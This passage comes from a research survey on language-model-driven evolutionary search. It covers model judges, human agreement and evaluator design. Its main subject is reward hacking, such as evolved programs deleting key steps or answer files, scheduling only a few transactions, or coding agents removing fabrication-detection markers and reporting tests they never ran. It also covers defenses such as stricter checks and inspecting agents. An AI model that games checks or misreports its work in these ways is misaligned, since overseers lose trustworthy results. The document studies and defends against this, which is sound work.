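One task was to write stories about a spy and a politician. The archive was a MAP-Elites grid with a single row of 20 cells, running from romance to horror. In each round, a 13-billion-parameter language model wrote a new story from a prompt containing a randomly chosen stored story and other examples. A second model then judged whether the new story was good and relevant to the topic, and whether it was romance or horror.

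The software used the probabilities the model assigned to these answers rather than the answers themselves. A higher probability of "yes" gave a higher quality score, and the relative probabilities of "romance" and "horror" determined the cell. The researchers made the cells narrower towards the ends of the row because equal steps in the model's output did not match equal changes in the stories. Other runs sorted stories by how happy or tragic the ending was, or evolved opinions about eating vegetables.

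Six people, all co-authors or colleagues, rated 140 texts from this search and several alternatives in a blind test. Two of them read each text, gave it a quality score from 1 to 5, and chose one of three labels, such as romance, horror or neither.

| Who is compared | How often the labels matched |
|---|---|
| Two people | 73% |
| The model and one person | 73% |
| The model and both people, when the two people agreed | 82% |
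| The same, without texts that both people labelled neutral | 95% |

The model matched a person's label as often as a second person did. The 95% figure covers only the clearest cases, and the sample had many of these because the researchers deliberately took texts from both ends of each row as well as the middle.

People agreed less about quality. Two people's scores for the same text differed by 0.9 points on average, and by two or three points for a fifth of the texts. The model's quality scores rose with the human ones over most of the range, but the relationship disappeared when the model's score was above 0.995 out of 1. The researchers suspect reward hacking, meaning that the search had found phrases that the model scored highly and people did not. This matters because a search that keeps only the highest-scoring text in each cell depends heavily on scores at the top of the range.

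The human ratings also changed the comparison between methods. By the model's scores, the evolutionary search did significantly better than the simplest alternative, which generated all its texts from one fixed prompt with no evolution. By the human scores, the two were almost level on a combined measure of quality and variety (0.772 for the search and 0.767 for the fixed prompt), and people rated the quality of the fixed-prompt texts slightly higher (4.13 compared with 3.90). These figures come from only 15 texts per method, so the order could easily change in a larger study.

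Using co-authors as raters weakens a study that aims to predict what the public would like, but it is more appropriate for testing whether a model can replace the designer's own judgement.

### What OMNI-EPIC and ASAL tested

OMNI-EPIC's study with 50 participants tested only the code that checks whether the robot succeeded. The paper's main results include no comparable test of the model that decides whether a task is interesting. Faldor and colleagues argue that evaluating a solution is often easier for a model than producing one. This may be true of many tasks, but it doesn't show that the model's judgments about which tasks are interesting match people's.

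Zhang and colleagues compared OMNI's judge with their own hand-written oracle, and they leave refining the judge with human ratings to future work.

Kumar and colleagues describe ASAL's measurements as human-aligned. They cite research in which foundation models represented images much as people do, but they do not report how often ASAL's own scores agree with human ratings. CLIP was trained on pictures from the internet, so its similarity scores may work less well for Lenia's patterns than for photographs. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* tested scoring texts by comparing embeddings, roughly as ASAL scores pictures, and people rated the results lower than those from a judge that answered questions.

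### Interesting mathematics problems

In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) directly tested judgements of interest using mathematics problems. They recruited 63 people online and gave each ten problems from a set of 18, most of them taken or adapted from American school competitions. Participants thought about each problem for at least a minute, then rated from 0 to 100 how interesting and how difficult it was. Twelve language models rated the same problems, with 20 responses from each.

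The researchers compared average ratings using R², the share of the variation in one set of ratings that the other set accounts for. R² ranged from 0.48 to 0.78 between people and models, and was 0.72 between two randomly chosen halves of the human participants. The best models therefore predicted people's average ratings about as well as other people did. These figures are imprecise because there were only 18 problems, and the 95% confidence interval for the human figure runs from 0.53 to 0.87. One of the problems was a control, "What is 28 + 13?", and including a problem so obviously dull tends to raise the agreement between any two raters.

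Most models did worse at matching the spread of human opinion. Mishra and colleagues compared two sets of ratings by measuring how far, on average, the ratings in one would have to move to match the other. The two halves of the human group were 9.5 points apart. Mistral 7B, a small model, was 12.4 points from the human ratings, while the much more capable GPT-5 and o3 were 21.2 and 21.9 points away. A weak model may match the spread partly because it answers inconsistently, so its closer match doesn't show that Mistral 7B understands differences in taste.

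Some models' ratings also seem to conflate interest with difficulty. R² between the two ratings averaged 0.47 for individual participants but was consistently about 0.9 or higher for the reasoning models. A designer who asked one of these models to select interesting problems would probably get difficult ones.

Mishra and colleagues asked 48 participants in the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad how important qualities such as a simple and elegant statement were in making a problem interesting. The participants' answers to each question covered the whole scale from "not important" to "very important", but most models, sampled 50 times, gave only one or two different answers.

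In the searches described so far, a model usually judges candidates that a model has written. Mishra and colleagues tested this case too. Three models wrote 90 competition problems, the researchers removed the invalid ones by hand, and 30 new participants supplied 360 ratings. People found the problems fairly interesting, and each model's problems averaged between 59 and 63 out of 100. But the best correlation between any model's ratings and the human ones was 0.336, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The R² figures for the earlier problems correspond to correlations of 0.69 to 0.88. Models that had agreed more with people about those problems did not tend to agree more with them about the new ones.

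Part of this drop may be due to the narrower range of problems. The new problems were all attempts at an interesting competition problem, with none as trivial as 28 + 13, and raters agree less when the candidates are similar. A search also narrows the range of candidates, so a designer can't assume that agreement measured on a varied set of human work will hold during the search.

### Research ideas before and after the work

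People can also be wrong about what is promising. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out project ideas about language models. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, had generated the other 24. The participants chose topics they knew and received a random idea within them. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote a short paper about the results. Then 58 experts wrote 181 reviews of the projects without knowing where the ideas had come from. Experts had scored the same ideas in an earlier study, before anyone carried them out.

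The table gives average scores from 1 to 10.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas scored higher than the human ideas before the work and lower afterwards, on every measure. With so few projects, the final difference could be due to chance. However, scores for the model's ideas fell more than scores for the human ideas, and this difference was statistically significant on all four measures.

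This study used human judges, so it doesn't test model judges directly, but it does show the limits of using human opinion as the standard. A model judge that agreed perfectly with the first group of experts would have preferred the model's ideas, and the experiments would not have supported that preference. Scores given before and after the experiments were mostly only weakly correlated, and the correlation was moderately negative for excitement about the model's ideas. Designers who care about results therefore need to test some of the ideas, whether people or models do the judging. Newer models may generate better ideas than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, but that would not make untested ideas easier to judge.

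### Judges that resemble the writer

In another experiment in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, GPT-4 wrote poems, rated them and classified their genre and tone. Its repeated scores for the same poem differed by no more than one point out of ten, but a model that scores consistently could still favour its own work. The human study covered only stories and opinions, so it did not check GPT-4's ratings of the poems.

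Self-preference, the bias in how a model judges its own answers, varies greatly between models. *UDA* (2025) compared how models rated their own answers with how other judges rated them. On Arena Hard, a standard set of test questions, the difference ranged from −38% to +90% across models, so some models rated their own answers lower than other judges did. On the paper's own dataset, the range was −21% to +56%.

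A model may also rate its own answers highly because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes earlier work that separated this explanation from bias by using tasks with answers that a program can check. For open-ended tasks without such answers, such as writing stories or proposing research ideas, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) examines writing style and data from the later stages of training as possible sources of the bias.

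If one model writes every candidate, self-preference can't favour one author over another, but it could still reduce variety. *Who Judges Matters* cites research that links self-preference to how predictable the judge finds a text. A judge that prefers predictable text would favour the model's most typical proposals, which the variation operator also produces most often. Selection would then strengthen the mutation bias instead of correcting it.

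Using a different model as the judge may not solve this problem, because different models may have similar tastes. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) gave many models 100 open-ended requests, each with many good answers. The average embedding similarity between two models' answers was between 71% and 82%, and some answers shared long passages word for word.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that *Artificial Hivemind* used answers to unrelated requests as its baseline. Two answers to the same request will have similar embeddings simply because they share a topic. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, 20% to 32% still exceeded a similarity of 0.8, the threshold for convergence in *Artificial Hivemind*. The original pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so shared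 topics may not explain all of the similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more diverse, and they leave open whether the "hivemind" is real.

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) avoids this problem by sorting ideas into types instead of comparing embeddings. It gave models the related work behind real papers and compared their ideas with those in the papers. The models' ideas covered a much narrower range. The models repeatedly combined a prominent technical concept with something closely related, while people were more likely to make a specific change, such as replacing a fragile component or separating two mechanisms that others had confused.

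Model judges can also share preferences with one another that people don't share. *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* (2026) studies AI agents that explore unfamiliar code. The model judges' ratings of how relevant the agents' conclusions were to the task correlated at 0.854 with one another but only 0.571 with a human annotator's ratings. The study used a single annotator, and any inconsistency in that person's ratings would lower the second figure.

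These two numbers limit what a panel of judges can achieve. If each of k judges has a correlation of h with the person and m with every other judge, and their scores have the same spread, the panel's average has this correlation with the person:

h / √(1/k + (1 − 1/k)m)

Suppose one judge's correlation with people is h = 0.571 and the judges' correlation with one another is m = 0.854. A panel of three judges then reaches a correlation with people of 0.60, and even an unlimited number would reach only 0.62. If m were 0.4, a large panel could reach 0.90, because adding judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

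### The best of a thousand candidates

Most of these studies measure agreement across a whole sample of candidates, but a search uses the few that the judge scores highest. Those candidates have high scores partly because they are good and partly because the judge has overrated them.

Suppose that the judge's scores and the candidates' true values are jointly normal, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that their correlation is 0.7, roughly the figure for the model that agreed least with people on Mishra and colleagues' first set of problems. The highest of 1,000 scores is 3.24 on average. Under these assumptions, a candidate's expected true value is its score multiplied by the correlation, so the winner's is 0.7 × 3.24, or 2.27, almost a full standard deviation below its score.

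| Candidates | Average score of the winner | Its expected true value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.08 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.76 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 3.40 | 1.46 |

A larger search makes the judge's score more misleading, but it also finds better candidates. A designer who allows for the error in the score may find this acceptable.

The outcome can be much worse if the judge makes rare, large errors. Suppose another judge scores 99% of texts exactly right but adds 10 to the scores of the other 1% because they contain a certain phrase. The correlation between score and true value is still about 0.7, so the two judges would look equally good in an ordinary study of agreement. About ten of the 1,000 texts contain the phrase, and the best of those is almost certain to win. Its expected true value is only about 1.5, because it is the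 best of about ten texts rather than the best of 1,000.

If the phrase's effect also varies enormously from text to text, the winner is the text with the largest error, and on average it is hardly better than a text picked at random. When errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme ones are much more common than in a normal distribution, the benefit of selection can nearly vanish even though the judge is right about almost every candidate.

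An evolutionary search can worsen the problem, because texts that contain the phrase become parents and a language model tends to imitate what is in its prompt. The phrase would then appear in far more than 1% of later candidates.

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* shows a mild form of the same problem. Its quality scores can't exceed 1, which limits the size of any single error. But in the single-row runs, each search produced 2,000 texts for 20 cells, so the winner in each cell was, on average, the best of about 100. At the very top of the scale, the scores no longer corresponded to human ratings.

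### People as the alternative

People are unreliable judges as well. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, the model agreed with a person on the labels as often as two people agreed with each other. The best-of-1,000 calculation also applies to a human judge whose ratings have the same correlation with true value.

Human judgement is also expensive. Si and colleagues paid participants $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or roughly $2,700 per idea and $114,000 for all 43 ideas. These totals exclude computing and the $50 paid for each review. Simple ratings cost far less, but a person still can't rate the hundreds of thousands of candidates that some searches produce. One advantage of this limit is that a search has fewer chances to find a person's blind spots if that person sees only 50 candidates.

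Designers can also improve a model judge by changing its prompt, which fixed OMNI's mistake about synonyms. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, giving the judge more worked examples led to stories that people rated more highly.

Designers can also combine several judges. Mishra and colleagues found that a pool of three Mistral models and o3 was 9.07 points from the human ratings, slightly closer than the two halves of the human group were to each other. A pool of GPT-5 and o3 was 20.6 points away, and adding more models to the best pool tended to make it worse, so designers have to test which models to combine. Even a pool that reproduces the spread of human opinion may choose the wrong winner if its members share the same errors, as the panel formula shows.

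Designers can also have people check the judge's decisions, and checking the highest-scoring candidates can reveal flaws that a random sample might miss. In the example with the misleading phrase, a random sample of 50 texts has about a 40% chance of including at least one text with the phrase. Most of the ten highest-scoring texts would contain it, so a person reading them would probably notice it and could change the judge before running the search again.

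## Reports from use: programs that exploit the evaluator

Evaluators written in code can also reward programs that don't do what the designer meant, and did so long before language models wrote mutations. Many of the 32 anecdotes in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describe searches that exploited the score using only random changes.

The closest parallels involve GenProg, which repairs faulty programs by evolving them until they pass a set of tests. In one evaluation, researchers gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. In another experiment, researchers scored each program by comparing its output with correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, and the test then gave perfect scores to it and its competitors.

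Charles Ofria, who studies digital organisms, wanted to block mutations that made his organisms copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant separately and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. But he used the same test inputs every time, and the organisms evolved to recognise them and stop copying themselves during the test. When he randomised the inputs, organisms evolved to use their faster methods only part of the time, so some still passed the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along whole lineages.

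Blind mutation can also produce exploits, so reports of exploits by language models don't show that informed variation causes them. A language model could make exploits more common because it can coordinate several changes at once, or rarer because it can read what the designer wants.

### Eleven mathematicians and AlphaEvolve

In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied how people deal with reward hacking. They gave 11 mathematicians from universities in the US and Europe access to AlphaEvolve for three months. The participants, some of whom rarely wrote code, chose their own problems in combinatorics, geometry and probability. They ran more than 2,300 experiments, and several of their discoveries led to published papers. The researchers drew on interviews, system logs and messages in a channel that the participants shared with AlphaEvolve's developers.

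To set up an experiment, a participant described a problem in ordinary language, and an AI assistant drafted the problem statement, the starting program and the evaluation function. The participant could revise these by chat or by hand and test them on a small scale before starting a search that might run for days. A second AI system, the critique agent, had a prompt in which the developers listed patterns that had previously led to reward hacking, and it checked the setup for them.

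With this interface, a model writes the first version of the criterion and the mathematician corrects it. One participant was glad not to have to write any code. However, when a participant asked the assistant to update a single function, it sometimes destroyed the rest of the evaluation code. Another did not realise for some time that they could edit the code by hand.

Bäuerle and colleagues call reward hacking a frequent failure in AlphaEvolve experiments. One participant said that often when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". In one case, a program defined its own list type and changed what "length" meant for it. The critique agent caught many common problems before a search began, but new exploits still often appeared once it was running.

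Participants dealt with this mainly by trial and error. They typically ran a short search, looked at what won, changed the setup and started again, and only later ran a search lasting several days. They seldom read the winning programs, which could be over 1,000 lines long. Instead they looked at the score chart and pictures of the mathematical objects the programs produced.

The researchers call this process "intentmaking", because participants were working out what they wanted as well as how to ask for it. For example, one participant was looking for a small set of hyperplanes (planes in higher dimensions) that together slice every edge of an object. A score that only counted hyperplanes didn't show whether the search was getting closer to a smaller set. The participant considered giving credit for slicing most of the edges, but pointed out that slicing 99% is a very different problem from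 slicing all of them. A developer suggested a heavy penalty for each missed edge, so that the search could pass through incomplete solutions while complete ones still scored higher. Partial credit often helps a search, but it also lets a program score points without solving the problem.

All the researchers work at Google DeepMind, which makes AlphaEvolve, and some of them helped to build it. Their report that reward hacking is frequent is believable partly because it doesn't make the product look good. Their praise for the critique agent needs more caution, and they acknowledge limited evidence that such tools work. They give no rate for reward hacking, so "frequent" could mean one experiment in twenty or one in two. They logged every evaluation function and every candidate, so they could presumably estimate a rate by auditing a random sample of the experiments.

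The participants could also ask the developers for help and had no strict limits on computing, advantages that many users lack. Someone who pays for every run may not be able to afford several exploratory searches to find the gaps in an evaluator.

### A compression method that compressed nothing

In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in full how two exploits fooled them at first. When a language model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token in the KV cache. For long prompts, this cache can take up more memory than the model itself. An eviction policy saves memory by choosing which tokens' results to throw away. The researchers used OpenEvolve to evolve such policies and scored them by how well a model could still answer questions about long texts.

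In a test that required policies to discard 88% of the cache, the best programs from two runs scored 95.6. The model scored 95.7 with the whole cache. The researchers found this suspiciously close, so they counted the tokens that each policy kept and found that both kept all of them. In each program, an edit had removed the step that cuts a ranked list of tokens down to the permitted number, and the evaluator did not check how many tokens remained.

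When the researchers restored the missing step and reran the test, one policy scored 68.2 and the other 27.0. The first had looked almost perfect, but it was slightly worse than ChunkKV, an existing hand-designed method that scored 69.2.

A longer run of 1,500 rounds had a similar problem. Comments in its starting program marked the token-selection step as off limits, but OpenEvolve did not enforce these marks, and its standard prompt did not tell the model about them. In round 1,073, the search found a genuine policy that scored 90.7 on a somewhat easier test, close to the 91.2 of the researchers' best policy. In round 1,264, a program that again lacked the selection step scored 95.6 and became the new best. Poudel and colleagues discarded it and reported the program from round 1,073.

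The evaluator now rejects any policy that keeps the wrong number of tokens, lists a token twice or lists one that doesn't exist. The researchers also propose that OpenEvolve reject any edit outside the permitted region. Only the output check would have caught all three exploits, because the first two were in code the model was allowed to change.

These exploits required no insight into the evaluator. Each consisted of deleting one short piece of code, which a random edit could also do, and the model that made them was a fairly small version of Qwen 3.5. The redefined list in the mathematicians' study is different, because a program has to define a new type, change its behaviour and use it in the right place before the score rises. Random mutation would rarely produce all three changes together. Language models therefore probably widen the range of exploits a search can find, but random mutation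 could also find some of the exploits that cause trouble in practice.

### How one exploit takes over a population

The same mechanisms that spread good programs through a search also spread high-scoring exploits. This can happen quickly under the settings in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, which introduces a search system called Vesper. Vesper has five islands with room for five programs each. It draws 70% of parents from the top fifth by score and the rest from the other four-fifths.

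A full island holds five programs, so the top fifth is a single program. If that program is an exploit, it will be the parent 70% of the time. Its offspring usually inherit the exploit, since most edits change something else. Once two of the five programs contain the exploit, the chance that the next parent has it is 0.7 + 0.3 × 1/4, or 77.5%. With four, it is 92.5%. Vesper also regularly copies each island's best programs to neighbouring islands, which introduces the exploit there.

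Once a program exploits the evaluator, the search can't easily remove the exploit. An offspring without it loses the extra points and ranks below its parent, so selection favors the parent. Elitism keeps the exploiting program in the archive until another program scores higher, and one that solves the task as intended may not be able to. Many systems also show the model high-scoring programs as examples, so it can copy the exploit into unrelated lineages. A MAP-Elites grid slows this spread because the exploit at first occupies only one cell, but longer or shorter variants can take over others.

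In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) measured how far such an exploit spread, using the logs of 600 runs across five tasks and three search systems. One task was to schedule 300 database transactions efficiently. Some programs scheduled only a handful and still received excellent scores from the evaluator. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the score it produced. In three runs, the exploit filled the whole upper part of the archive, so the researchers had to leave those runs out of their corrected results.

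Researchers compared evolution with independent sampling. On a scheduling task, the best program from the evolutionary system AdaEvolve appeared to score 5.06 times as high as the best sampled program, but it had exploited the evaluator by scheduling only 3 of the 300 transactions. When the researchers counted only programs that scheduled every transaction, the ratio fell to 1.02.

Reporting the best of many runs increases the risk that the reported program is an exploit. If each run has a 5% chance of finding an exploit that outscores every honest program, the best result from 40 runs will be an exploit 87% of the time.

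The sampled programs came from the same model, and few of them can have contained this exploit, because otherwise the original ratio would have been close to 1. This suggests that repeated editing and selection helped the search reach it. But the evidence comes from one task, and in all 40 runs of EvoX, another of the three systems, the best program scheduled every transaction. Whether an exploit appears therefore depends on the search around the model as well as on the model's proposals.

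### Stricter scores and new test data

Google Cloud advises AlphaEvolve users to compute scores in ordinary code rather than ask a language model for them. This removes the biases of a model judge, but all the exploits described so far worked against evaluators written in code.

Google Cloud recommends heavier penalties if a search ignores constraints. Suppose the objective is the score minus w times the penalty, and breaking a constraint raises the score by 10 and the penalty by 4. A program that breaks the constraint then gains 6 points if w = 1 but loses 2 if w = 3. The designer has to set w above 2.5, but may not know how much a program can gain until the search produces one that breaks the constraint. This is presumably why Google Cloud says that users may need two or three trial runs to set the weights of a score with several parts. The mathematicians' experience supports this advice.

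The same guidance suggests treating even hard constraints as penalties, so that nearly correct programs score better than badly wrong ones. Poudel and colleagues instead rejected every policy that kept the wrong number of tokens. Rejection is safer when a program can easily satisfy the constraint, as it can by counting tokens. A penalty is more useful when legal solutions are rare and the search has to approach them gradually, as with the hyperplanes.

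Google Cloud also recommends checking winners on data that the search did not use. This can reveal overfitting, which was a problem in the recorded runs from programming contests. The guidance also recommends that the evaluator use the same random numbers every time. The check is especially important in that case, because Ofria's organisms adapted to that kind of regularity.

Testing on new data doesn't reveal an exploit that works on any data, so a policy that keeps the whole cache will score just as well on new questions. Oved and colleagues found another example in a task where programs plan data transfers between cloud regions. The evaluator calculated the cost from connection data that the program supplied, so a program could make its plan look cheaper than it was. Running these programs again gave the same false costs. The researchers discovered the problem only by comparing the programs'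 connections with those in the real network.

Google Cloud gives no evidence for its recommendations, but several address failures that other researchers have reported. For instance, it advises users to confirm that the code outside the editable region hasn't changed, a check that would have caught the exploit in Poudel and colleagues' longest run.

### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

Designers can also stop programs from changing the conditions of the test. In *Progress over Points* (2025), a language model evolves code to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The model may edit any part of the code, so a program could appear faster by using easier data or changing how it measures error. To prevent this, the evaluator sets the training data, validation data, validation text length and error measure at run time, overriding the program's own settings. The best evolved program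 finished in 172.7 seconds, compared with 175.2 for the previous record. The override protects only the settings that the designers thought to include, and the paper does not compare it with an unprotected version to show how many exploits it prevented.

Another option is to limit what the model can edit. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), which covers the use of these searches in computer systems research, reports that reward hacking was much more frequent and harder to spot when the model could rewrite whole files than when it made targeted edits. In one task, a program had to spread work evenly among the expert networks of a language model, and it achieved a good balance by giving 97% of those networks no weight. However, AlphaEvolve did worse when its developers allowed it to change only one function.

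### A second agent that inspects candidates

Vesper uses an AI agent to inspect each program after the evaluator has scored it. If the agent decides that the program exploits the evaluator, the program can't become a parent. Its developers at NEC tested this on the 26-circle packing problem, with two runs per condition. The table shows the runs where the program-writing agents had no access to a database of earlier attempts. The number of programs and the share rejected are averages, and the scores are the best from either run.

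| Model writing the programs | Inspection | Programs per run | Rejected as exploits | Highest recorded score | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 452 | – | over 10 billion | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 110 | – | 2.63586 | 2.63586 |

Without inspection, the highest-scoring program from GPT-5.2-Codex reported an impossible total radius of over 10 billion. Inspection kept such programs out of the results. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* concludes that inspection improved the stronger model's search, but the best valid scores in its table are equal with and without inspection. When agents could consult the database, the best score was lower with inspection (2.63110) than without it (2.63599).

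An exploit therefore doesn't always ruin a search. The runs without inspection may have found their best packing before the exploit spread, or on an island it hadn't reached. Circle packing is also an easy case, because no valid packing can have a total close to 3. The researchers used that limit to remove false scores afterwards, and a designer could easily build the same limit into the evaluator. An inspecting agent is more useful when nobody knows which scores are impossible.

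Inspection uses part of the budget, which may be why the weaker model did worse with it. The inspecting agent is a model judge, so it can reject sound programs or miss exploits. The 7.8% is therefore the share it rejected, not a confirmed rate of reward hacking. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes a similar check in reinforcement learning, where a model judge reads each program before it runs. If the judge finds an exploit, the program doesn't run and receives a reward of −0.5.

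### Do language models make the problem worse?

Vesper's developers conclude that more capable models exploit evaluators more often, because the inspecting agent rejected programs from GPT-5.2-Codex but none from GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. The weaker model's runs without inspection contained no absurd scores either, which supports the finding for this task. But the comparison covers only two models on one problem, with few runs, and other reports suggest otherwise. The exploits that Poudel and colleagues reported came from a small model. *Frontis-MA1* reports that reward hacking was a particular problem with the smaller models its developers trained early on. A typical program shuffled the sample answer file supplied with the task and submitted it.

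Both patterns could be real. A weak model may submit something worthless because it can't do the task, while a strong one may find exploits that a weak one would miss. The rate would then depend on how hard the task is for the model, and no general rule about capability would hold.

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Finds A Way* that foundation models have not solved reward hacking and can "supercharge" it. Their collection of 26 anecdotes is a sequel to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* and covers other kinds of machine learning as well as evolution. The anecdotes show that reward hacking has persisted, but they are poor evidence that it has grown. Both collections consist of stories chosen because they were surprising, and the editors of the earlier one chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions. Neither collection includes a count of the searches in which nothing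 went wrong.

Published cases are also an unrepresentative sample of exploits. Researchers are unlikely to write about exploits they fixed quickly, and they can't report those they never noticed. Poudel and colleagues became suspicious because their scores were almost the maximum, and a policy that gained less from its exploit might have gone unnoticed. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than the reports suggest.

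Testing whether language models cause more reward hacking than random mutation would require running both in the same search, with the same starting programs and evaluator. The evaluator should have realistic gaps, and a stricter hidden evaluator should check every candidate without affecting selection. Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran a language model and random mutation in the same loop, but they compared how well each solved the problem, and FunSearch's fixed solver ruled out illegal answers from both. The hidden check could follow *EvilGenie* (2025), a set of programming problems modified to make reward hacking possible, which uses extra tests, model judges, checks for edited test files and human review to detect it.

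Such a study should count how often parents that do not exploit the evaluator produce offspring that do, as well as how many exploits exist at the end. The final count alone could make one early exploit with hundreds of descendants look like hundreds of separate discoveries. The study would also need many runs. If 10% of searches with one operator and 30% with the other ended in an exploit, researchers would need about 60 runs of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

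The result could also depend on whether exploits are counted per proposal or per search. Suppose a random edit has a one-in-100,000 chance of creating an exploit and a language model's edit has a one-in-1,000 chance. Per proposal, the model is 100 times as likely to create one. But a search with a million random edits would create about ten exploits from parents that don't already exploit the evaluator, while a search with 1,000 model calls would create about one. A designer choosing between two searches needs the rate per search, but the rate per proposal shows what informed variation itself contributes.

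Researchers could also vary what the language model reads. One prompt would contain only the parent program and its score. A second would also state the designer's intention and that solutions violating it are invalid, which Google Cloud already suggests when penalties fail. If that instruction reduced the rate of exploits, designers would have a defence that random mutation can't offer. A third prompt would include the evaluator's code, to test Google Cloud's recommendation to keep the scoring code in a separate file that the model can't see.

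## Systems that change their own rules of variation or selection

Some researchers let a search edit its own components, such as the objective that guides training, the program that writes mutations, or the judge that scores candidates. This is the opposite of protecting the evaluator by hiding its code from the language model. Promptbreeder, which evolves its own mutation prompts, is a mild case of such self-editing.

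Arguably, letting a system rewrite its own rules of variation or selection only moves the designer's control up a level, because a rewrite succeeds only if it raises some higher score that the designer sets. Whether this is true depends on what each system can edit and what score is used to evaluate its edits.

### Models that write the objective

In reinforcement learning, the reward function is the rule that gives a robot points for its behaviour. The obvious reward function often works badly. A robot that earns points only for a complete somersault may never complete one by accident, so engineers write reward functions that also give points for partial progress, usually working them out by trial and error.

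In Eureka (2023), GPT-4 reads the simulator's code and a description of the task, then writes several reward functions. The software trains a simulated robot with each one, scores how well the trained robots perform the task, and returns the results to GPT-4 so that it can write better reward functions. GPT-4 can change the reward functions freely, but it cannot change the task score, which people chose.

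*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar task, which shows why the best reward for training may differ from the score used to evaluate the result. The score is the greatest height that a four-legged robot's torso reaches. A reward based directly on this score produced 0.348, and training for height tends to get stuck on robots that stand tall without jumping. Evolved rewards almost always led to jumping, with a median score of 0.372. AlphaEvolve similarly rewrote the loss inside its matrix programs while the score used to evaluate those programs stayed the same.

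George Tsoukalas and colleagues apply this arrangement to mathematics in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025). Their software builds up a theory by defining concepts and making conjectures, so it needs a way to judge which are worth pursuing. Whereas OMNI gets such judgements directly from a language model, this system uses a language model to evolve short programs that calculate how interesting a concept or conjecture is. The search favours programs that lead to known concepts in areas such as elementary number theory.

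People can read the winning measure, unlike the weights of a model judge. But its higher score is based only on mathematics that people already know, so the score can show whether the measure leads to familiar good ideas, but not whether it could be used to recognise a good idea that nobody has had.

### Coding agents that edit themselves

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible to find in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests.

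The candidates are coding agents, which are programs that give a language model prompts, tools and a sequence of steps to follow. An agent can edit all of this code, but the model's weights stay the same.

The search starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, the software picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent analyses the logs of its own attempts at the benchmark, proposes one new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. When the benchmark is SWE-bench, a set of faults from real Python projects, the new agent first tries 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, whatever its score, and tries another 50. The most promising agents try 140 more.

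Each agent is both a candidate and a variation operator. Zhang and colleagues chose programming tasks because editing an agent is programming, so an agent that scores well should also be better at improving itself. The agents could not change the benchmark, the rules of the archive or the method for selecting parents.

The best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had gained features such as replacing a single passage instead of a whole file, and having a model pick the best of several attempts. The best agent on SWE-bench roughly matched the best human-designed open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced.

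Some of the improvement carried over to other tests. The agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, about twice the first agent's share. The agent evolved on Polyglot showed a much smaller gain on SWE-bench, solving 24.5% compared with the first agent's 20.0%. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the model used during the search, the agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5% of tasks and the first agent solved 19.0%. These results make it unlikely that the agents had mainly learned the quirks of one benchmark.

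The full system did better than two ablated versions. In one, the first agent made all the changes, and progress soon slowed. In the other, each new agent replaced the previous one and there was no archive, and a bad change made later improvements harder. On SWE-bench, the best agent's ancestors included two that scored worse than their parents. A search that accepted only improvements would have discarded them.

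Coding agents sometimes claim to have used a tool when they haven't, for instance by reporting the results of tests they never ran. Zhang and colleagues made a preliminary attempt to evolve agents that fabricate less. In one reported case, an agent left the problem unfixed and passed the check by removing the markers used to detect fabrication. It could do this without changing the scoring rule because the rule depended on records that the agent's own code produced.

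### Changing how changes are made

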